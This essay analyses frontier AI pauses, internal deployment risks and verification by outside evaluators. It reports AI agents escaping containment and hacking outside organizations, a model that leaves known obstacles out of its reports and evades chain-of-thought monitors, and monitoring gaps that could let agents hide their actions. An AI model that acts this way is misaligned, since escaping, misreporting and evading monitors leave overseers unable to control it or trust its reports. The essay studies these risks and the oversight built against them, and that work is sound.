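GPT-6.2 Astra had a weakness similar to one of those that had stopped its predecessor. OpenAI said in the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thought the similar scores suggested that alignment was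 getting worse, because he expected tests to become more misleading as models improved.

OpenAI may have found that the fault was much milder in GPT-6.2 than in GPT-6.1, or that its other safeguards made up for it. Failing to mention an obstacle is also less serious than hiding an unauthorized action. But without comparable figures for the two models or a published limit, outsiders can't tell whether the model had improved enough or OpenAI had accepted more risk. The release does show that a model can get worse in one area and still pass the review.

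### The danger before the first review

A review before release comes too late for a model that is already dangerous in training. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, published in July, argued this from two cases OpenAI had disclosed that month. The long-horizon model was available only inside the company, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such incidents to a new plane crashing during a test flight and hitting people who were not on board.

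Using a model internally carries risks besides escape. Researchers sometimes use versions of a model without the usual refusals, and a malicious employee could use one to attack outside targets or steal weights. Models also increasingly help to build their successors. Transformer reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power used for writing internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months. A misaligned model doing this work could corrupt experiments or hide inconvenient results without leaving the company's network.

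The November scheme has three stages, so a model is reviewed only twice, each time before it advances to the next stage. By the first review, it has already gone through much of its training. OpenAI addresses this by containing the research environment before it trusts the model. The safety documentation it proposed in September for frontier RL runs also fills this gap.

Control Room, the system that can stop individual research jobs, provides a backup in case containment fails. It is designed to refuse all requests for model output if the Control Room service breaks down (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*), so a fault should stop research jobs instead of leaving them to run unchecked.

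This is a good answer to the complaint about timing, because OpenAI can restrict a model's network access before knowing whether the model is aligned, and can test a sandbox by attacking it before putting the model inside. But it depends on containment, which failed in July and again in September. It also works better against escapes than against the other dangers, such as a malicious employee, who may have the authority to change the sandbox.

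Containment protects least against a model that sabotages the ordinary work it is given. If a model writes code or grades training data for its successor, researchers take the results out of the sandbox and use them. They need to check the work and have evidence that the model was not trying to mislead them. Even during research, then, developers may need some evidence about a model's alignment, depending on how people will use its output.

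Reviews before internal use could become more important if developers stop releasing their strongest models. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian report based on interviews by Axios, describes a debate at OpenAI and Anthropic over whether to keep future frontier models inside the labs or stop training more advanced ones. Neither company had announced either step for its next generation of models. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model inside the company does not eliminate the risks.

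If a developer never released a model, the review before internal deployment would be its last. No customers would report the model's failures, and the developer might not publish a system card for it. Employees could still use it to write code, run experiments and train the next model.

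## What the pauses cost and who can check them

A pause slows a developer's progress even when no customer is waiting, because people and computers that could have made its models more capable do something else or sit idle. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their 2026 pauses as costly. Outsiders have to trust the companies for most of that, and for their claims that work stopped and that it was safe to start again.

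### Delay, staff and computing power

In August OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. The only figures it published were a two-week pause in RL training on models meant for deployment, and monitoring that uses about a fifth as much computing power as the inference it checks. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also shifted resources towards safety.

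OpenAI says the September pause also hurt it competitively, according to the Turkish outlet A News. Nobody outside the company can separate that harm from the effect of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI did in the same fortnight for different reasons. Even without the pause, its next Astra model might not have come out any sooner.

Anthropic has disclosed more about the staff it reassigned. If the roughly 150 product engineers it moved in the spring each spent three months on security, reliability and privacy, their work came to about 37 engineer-years. The more than 100 employees it was moving in the autumn include leaders of its capabilities work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, so that work may suffer more than if it had lost the same number of other staff.

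Estimates of other losses depend on guesses about what rivals would have done. Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Outsiders could in principle check the dates, but not the size of the lead.

Amodei also called the six-week delay to pretraining "substantial". According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, his reason was that the leading US developers tend to be within a few months of each other and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-12-month lead.

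Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on November 30, the day Amodei published his essay, but the rise is poor evidence that the delay cost the company little. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its October filing. Tech Trenches adds that index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes.

### Whether the computers just do other work

Skeptics object that a partial pause only moves computing power from one job to another. OpenAI had other uses for that computing power. In September, the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because customers' use of Astra was straining its capacity (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

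The best evidence for the objection comes from Anthropic. METR reviewed the company's internal data from August 12 to October 29 and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. Anthropic's summer pause in higher-risk RL environments therefore did not stop it from completing new models.

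METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, though it considered that number very uncertain. It was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. If METR is right, a company that pauses a training run can still make progress by using the freed computers to run its existing models as research assistants.

One argument is that better assistants come from the largest training runs, so holding those back delays everything that depends on the next model. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to make up for some of the delay but by no means all.

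A simple model combines the two. If a run starts *D* weeks late and other work recovers a share *f* of the lost progress, the net delay is

*D* × (1 − *f*)

With a six-week delay and an invented *f* of one third, the net delay is four weeks. If progress is now twice as fast as before, those four weeks equal about eight weeks of progress at the old pace, or between 5 and 12 across METR's range for the speedup. Anthropic has not published an estimate of *f*, and *f* matters more here than the length of the delay.

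The objection is a serious problem only for the claim that such pauses slow the race between developers. When OpenAI stopped jobs in insecure environments and gave their computers to jobs in secure ones, it reduced the risk of another escape, even if its research went just as fast.

### Comparing the pauses with their disclosure

| Work held back | Stopped | Public learned of the stop | Resumed | Public learned of the restart |
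|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use of OpenAI's long-horizon model | Before July | July 20 | Several weeks before July 20 | July 20 |
| OpenAI's RL on models meant for deployment | July 20 to August 4 | August 18 | August 3 to 18 | August 18 |
| OpenAI's Astra work below the new requirements | August 7 | August 7 | Some by August 18 | August 18 |
| OpenAI's largest RL run | By August 18 | August 18 | August 28 | By September 1 |
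| Most work on OpenAI's most capable models | September 20 to 26 | By September 26 | October 1 | October 23 |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations | July 23 | July 30 | By August 31 | August 31 |
| Anthropic's higher-risk RL environments | After the July incidents | August 31 | Mostly by August 31 | August 31 |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run | Due in November | October 26 | January at the earliest | Not yet applicable |

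In three of these cases, most or all of the work had resumed by the time the public heard that it had stopped. Nobody outside the companies could have checked those pauses while they were in force, or argued that they should last longer. OpenAI, by contrast, was quick to announce its September pause but was not quick to announce the restart.

Even a pause announced in advance is hard to check. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the run begin. It still infers that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how long the delay was or how much work continued.

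### What METR and Redwood Research saw at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, had people inside OpenAI twice in the summer of 2026. During the shorter visit, they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. They wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They studied how the agents had behaved but did not examine which jobs OpenAI stopped afterwards.

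The other visit was a trial of deeper access, from July 21 to August 11. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They were accompanied by OpenAI employees and worked on company devices that never left the building.

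METR found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from it. METR also estimated that only 75% to 94% of the agent traffic inside OpenAI from models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. The rest would have gone unmonitored even if the system had worked perfectly.

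OpenAI says it has since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. Their estimate also describes the system as it was on or before July 21, and OpenAI was already expanding it during their visit. By OpenAI's own account, the monitoring flagged an escape within 15 minutes in September, which is some evidence that it had improved.

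Two independent researchers were working inside OpenAI for at least a week of its two-week pause in RL training, whichever of the possible dates is right, but nobody had asked them to check the pause. Adding that to their task would probably have been easy compared with examining the monitoring system, because a list of running jobs is much simpler than the code that monitors them.

The public learned little from the visit. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed. They said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

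### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR had wider access at Anthropic, including data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In his statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

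His concern is reasonable, since a report meant to warn about fast progress shouldn't speed it up. But because of the redactions, the public has to rely on METR's judgment, and METR said even its own researchers were unsure how to interpret some of the data.

The finding also bears on whether Anthropic's own policy calls for a delay. Its two conditional duties to delay apply to models that plausibly double the pace of AI progress, among others. If the total pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone accounts for a factor of about

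1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

This is below two, but METR's range extends well above two. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy. Crossing the threshold would not by itself require a delay, because Anthropic's duties also depend on what its competitors are doing.

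METR's report on the pace of research is separate from its investigation of the hacking incidents. Anthropic was preparing records for the investigation in August. The investigation is more relevant to whether Anthropic repaired its test environments, but neither is specifically meant to confirm that paused work stayed paused.

### Evaluators who stay inside the company

Evaluators who visit for a few weeks can establish that a control worked at the time, but someone has to stay, or return with little notice, to check that it keeps working. In September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to accepting embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access similar to an employee's. Altman promised the same kind of access at OpenAI, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*.

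Amodei wrote that by November 30 Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Earlier that month, McCandlish had said that METR's report was separate from that program. OpenAI's trial with METR and Redwood was useful preparation, but it ended a month before Altman made his promise, so it doesn't show that he has kept it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September, advocated similar steps across the industry but is voluntary.

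Reuters has reported that the companies worry evaluators could take secrets to competitors. The concern is fair for evaluators who can read source code, but it is less of an obstacle to checking a pause, because an evaluator could confirm that a job had stopped without learning how the training works. An evaluator with access to a tamper-proof log of the permissions in OpenAI's Control Room could confirm when a job stopped and which requirement it met before it restarted. The evaluator would still need a way to find jobs that never appeared in the log.

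Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also planned, as of late September, to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Zvi. Such a body could define "restricted network access", so that two companies claiming to have it would mean the same thing. Agreeing to slow down together is legally riskier, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Zvi argues that this problem disappears if the companies are responding to a law or a lawsuit.

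### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of internal use, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state cannot use the law to order a pause, and developers don't have to disclose one, although they may have to report an incident that led to it. SB 53 does forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and this ban could cover a false claim to have stopped work.

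OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a much lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. But it covers a narrower range of uses. It applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and to internal use only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model gets around oversight.

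If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI promises not to deploy the model without further safeguards, but it makes no equally clear promise to stop training it. OpenAI says it may approve "continued development and internal use" when the risk is acceptable, which suggests that it should not approve them when the risk is unacceptable.

OpenAI also writes that it has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. This weakens the argument that "cannot rule out" was not yet enough to make Astra a Critical model in August.

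New York's RAISE Act also relies on published frameworks and incident reports, but it takes effect on January 1, 2027, too late to have applied to OpenAI's pauses. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI supports these two measures and Illinois's SB 315, and he encourages other states to adopt the safeguards they share. He also writes that shared standards are still needed on when development should slow or stop, so he evidently doesn't think any of the three measures provides them.

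The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a pause. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they would have to add safeguards or hold back the work.

However, the developer makes that judgment itself. The EU's rules also focus on models offered on the European market, so they may not cover a model used only inside the company. The European Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market, which would stop sales but not training. Signatories report mainly to the EU's AI Office, and the code doesn't require them to announce a pause publicly.

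| Rule | Can it require a pause in development? | Must a developer disclose a pause? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, though a developer must publish its own rules | No, but it must report critical incidents to the state |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | No | No, but it must report safety incidents to the state |
| Illinois's SB 315 | OpenAI's endorsement suggests not | Not among the duties OpenAI describes |
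| EU Code of Practice | In effect, if the signatory judges the risk unacceptable | Not to the public |

Securities law did more than any of these to make a pause public. Anthropic first disclosed the pretraining delay among the risk factors in its stock market filing, where it also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A company must tell investors about risks to its business, so its duty to disclose a pause depends on how much it expects the pause to cost. This means a short pause that cost little might never appear in a filing.

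A court could in theory order a halt. In late September, Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order stopping OpenAI from developing ChatGPT until it had guardrails approved by a third party. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on industry-wide policies. Zvi notes that some commentators doubted the First Amendment would allow such an order.

OpenAI supports a legal duty to notify organizations promptly if its models break through the organizations' security and reach protected systems or information during development. The Straits Times reported that by October 23, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Under such a law, victims would learn about incidents, but the public might still know little about the pauses that followed.

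### The cost of pausing alone

A developer that pauses alone bears all the losses from pausing, while every developer benefits if the pause prevents a disaster. OpenAI made a related complaint on November 30, according to the Greek technology site Infocom. The company said it had to make safety decisions without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards, and gave its September pause as an example.

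Checking a pause and affording one are therefore connected. Suppose a developer values the safety gained from a pause at *B*, pausing while its rivals continue costs it *C*, and the chance that they pause too is *q*. If a shared pause costs it no ground, it should pause when

*B* > (1 − *q*) × *C*

With invented values of 2 for *B* and 6 for *C*, the developer should pause only if *q* is above two thirds. An evaluator who can confirm that rivals have stopped raises *q* without changing *B* or *C*. If *B* is larger than *C*, the developer should pause whatever its rivals do. OpenAI and Anthropic did pause several times without any agreement.

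There is little evidence that the developers that paused fell behind their competitors for long. Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 family between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). But OpenAI and Anthropic also released new models in November, and Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest stock market listing on record. The pauses could still set developers back later, because the training runs they delayed are for future models.

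### OpenAI's proposal of November 30

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards based on two principles. The first would limit how far AI may surpass human abilities, and the limits could change as safety techniques and human abilities improve, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The second would require developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main requirement would be that people can still monitor the model reliably.

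These thresholds would work like the gates described earlier, but all the leading developers would share them. OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of *p*ᵢ at each of *N* steps, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better.

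Perplexity changes smoothly as models improve, which helps in setting thresholds in advance, but it is hard to compare between companies. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/16, for a perplexity of 16. Another splits the same word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, so the whole word still has a probability of 1/16, but the perplexity per token is 4. To compare results, developers would have to agree on the text and on the unit they count.

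According to Infocom, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that comparisons between laboratories are difficult and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The second problem is serious because OpenAI's pauses mostly concerned reinforcement learning and agents using tools. Effective compute, the measure in Anthropic's old policy, had the same weakness. OpenAI would also use other evaluations, and would have to rely mostly on them for models that improve mainly through reinforcement learning.

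OpenAI published its models' progress on the measure to help create a common benchmark, but outsiders cannot verify the figures because they come from the company's internal code. OpenAI also did not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do. In June, Altman and Pachocki had suggested an international organization that could slow frontier development when needed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

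### Anthropic's proposals for a law

Amodei published his proposals a few hours before OpenAI's. He wants a law that applies only to companies at the frontier and has five parts:

- **Risk assessments:** companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would report serious incidents.
- **Testing and audits:** government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
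- **Embedded evaluators:** every frontier company would have to accept them, in a system modeled on banking supervision.
- **A waiting period:** for 60 to 90 days, a much more capable new model could not help build its successors, except through safety work.
- **Pacing:** an agency would set capability thresholds that models could not pass without matching improvements in safety and security.

The second part would give regulators a power that none of the four existing measures appears to include. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power, but he proposed no threshold values.

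Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the waiting period to itself as an experiment. Going by METR's dates, a model finished on July 31 could begin helping with research on August 14 under Anthropic's rule, but not until between September 29 and October 29 under the proposed law. By then, Anthropic had finished at least one more model. The longer wait could therefore keep each model from speeding up work on the next, while a 14-day wait would barely interfere.

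Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capability work, and that the essay does not say whether anyone checks the 14 days. The same problem would arise under a law, since a study of how a model reasons could serve either purpose. An embedded evaluator could examine the doubtful cases, as Amodei suggests.

Anthropic had been less ambitious in private. Tech Trenches describes a leaked draft bill that the company was promoting in Congress in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state rules. Amodei now says states should be free to go further than federal law, and an Anthropic policy lead had already said the company would revise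 that part of the bill. It is unclear which version Anthropic will push for once Congress starts bargaining.

### Opponents and critics

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the slowdown that Amodei called for in September, but Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected to the November proposals because they would give officials a kill switch over AI but don't specify who would control those officials. He also argued that rules only large companies can afford to follow would let those companies shut out new competitors.

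Amodei's exemption for smaller developers answers part of this second objection, but a startup would still face the full cost as soon as it reached the frontier. The first objection is harder to dismiss, because a regulator that can block training could use that power to punish a company it dislikes. The law would therefore need clear thresholds and a right to appeal. Leaving the decision to the companies avoids that danger but lets them judge their own safety.

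Others think the proposals are too weak. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. He says a US law could not provide a slowdown that long without an international agreement, because the American lead over China is much shorter. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing the lead.

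Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first. His proposals and Lifland's both depend on how far ahead the United States is. If the lead is 6 to 12 months, a 90-day wait would use up a quarter to half of it, unless Chinese developers slowed down too or chip export controls held them back.
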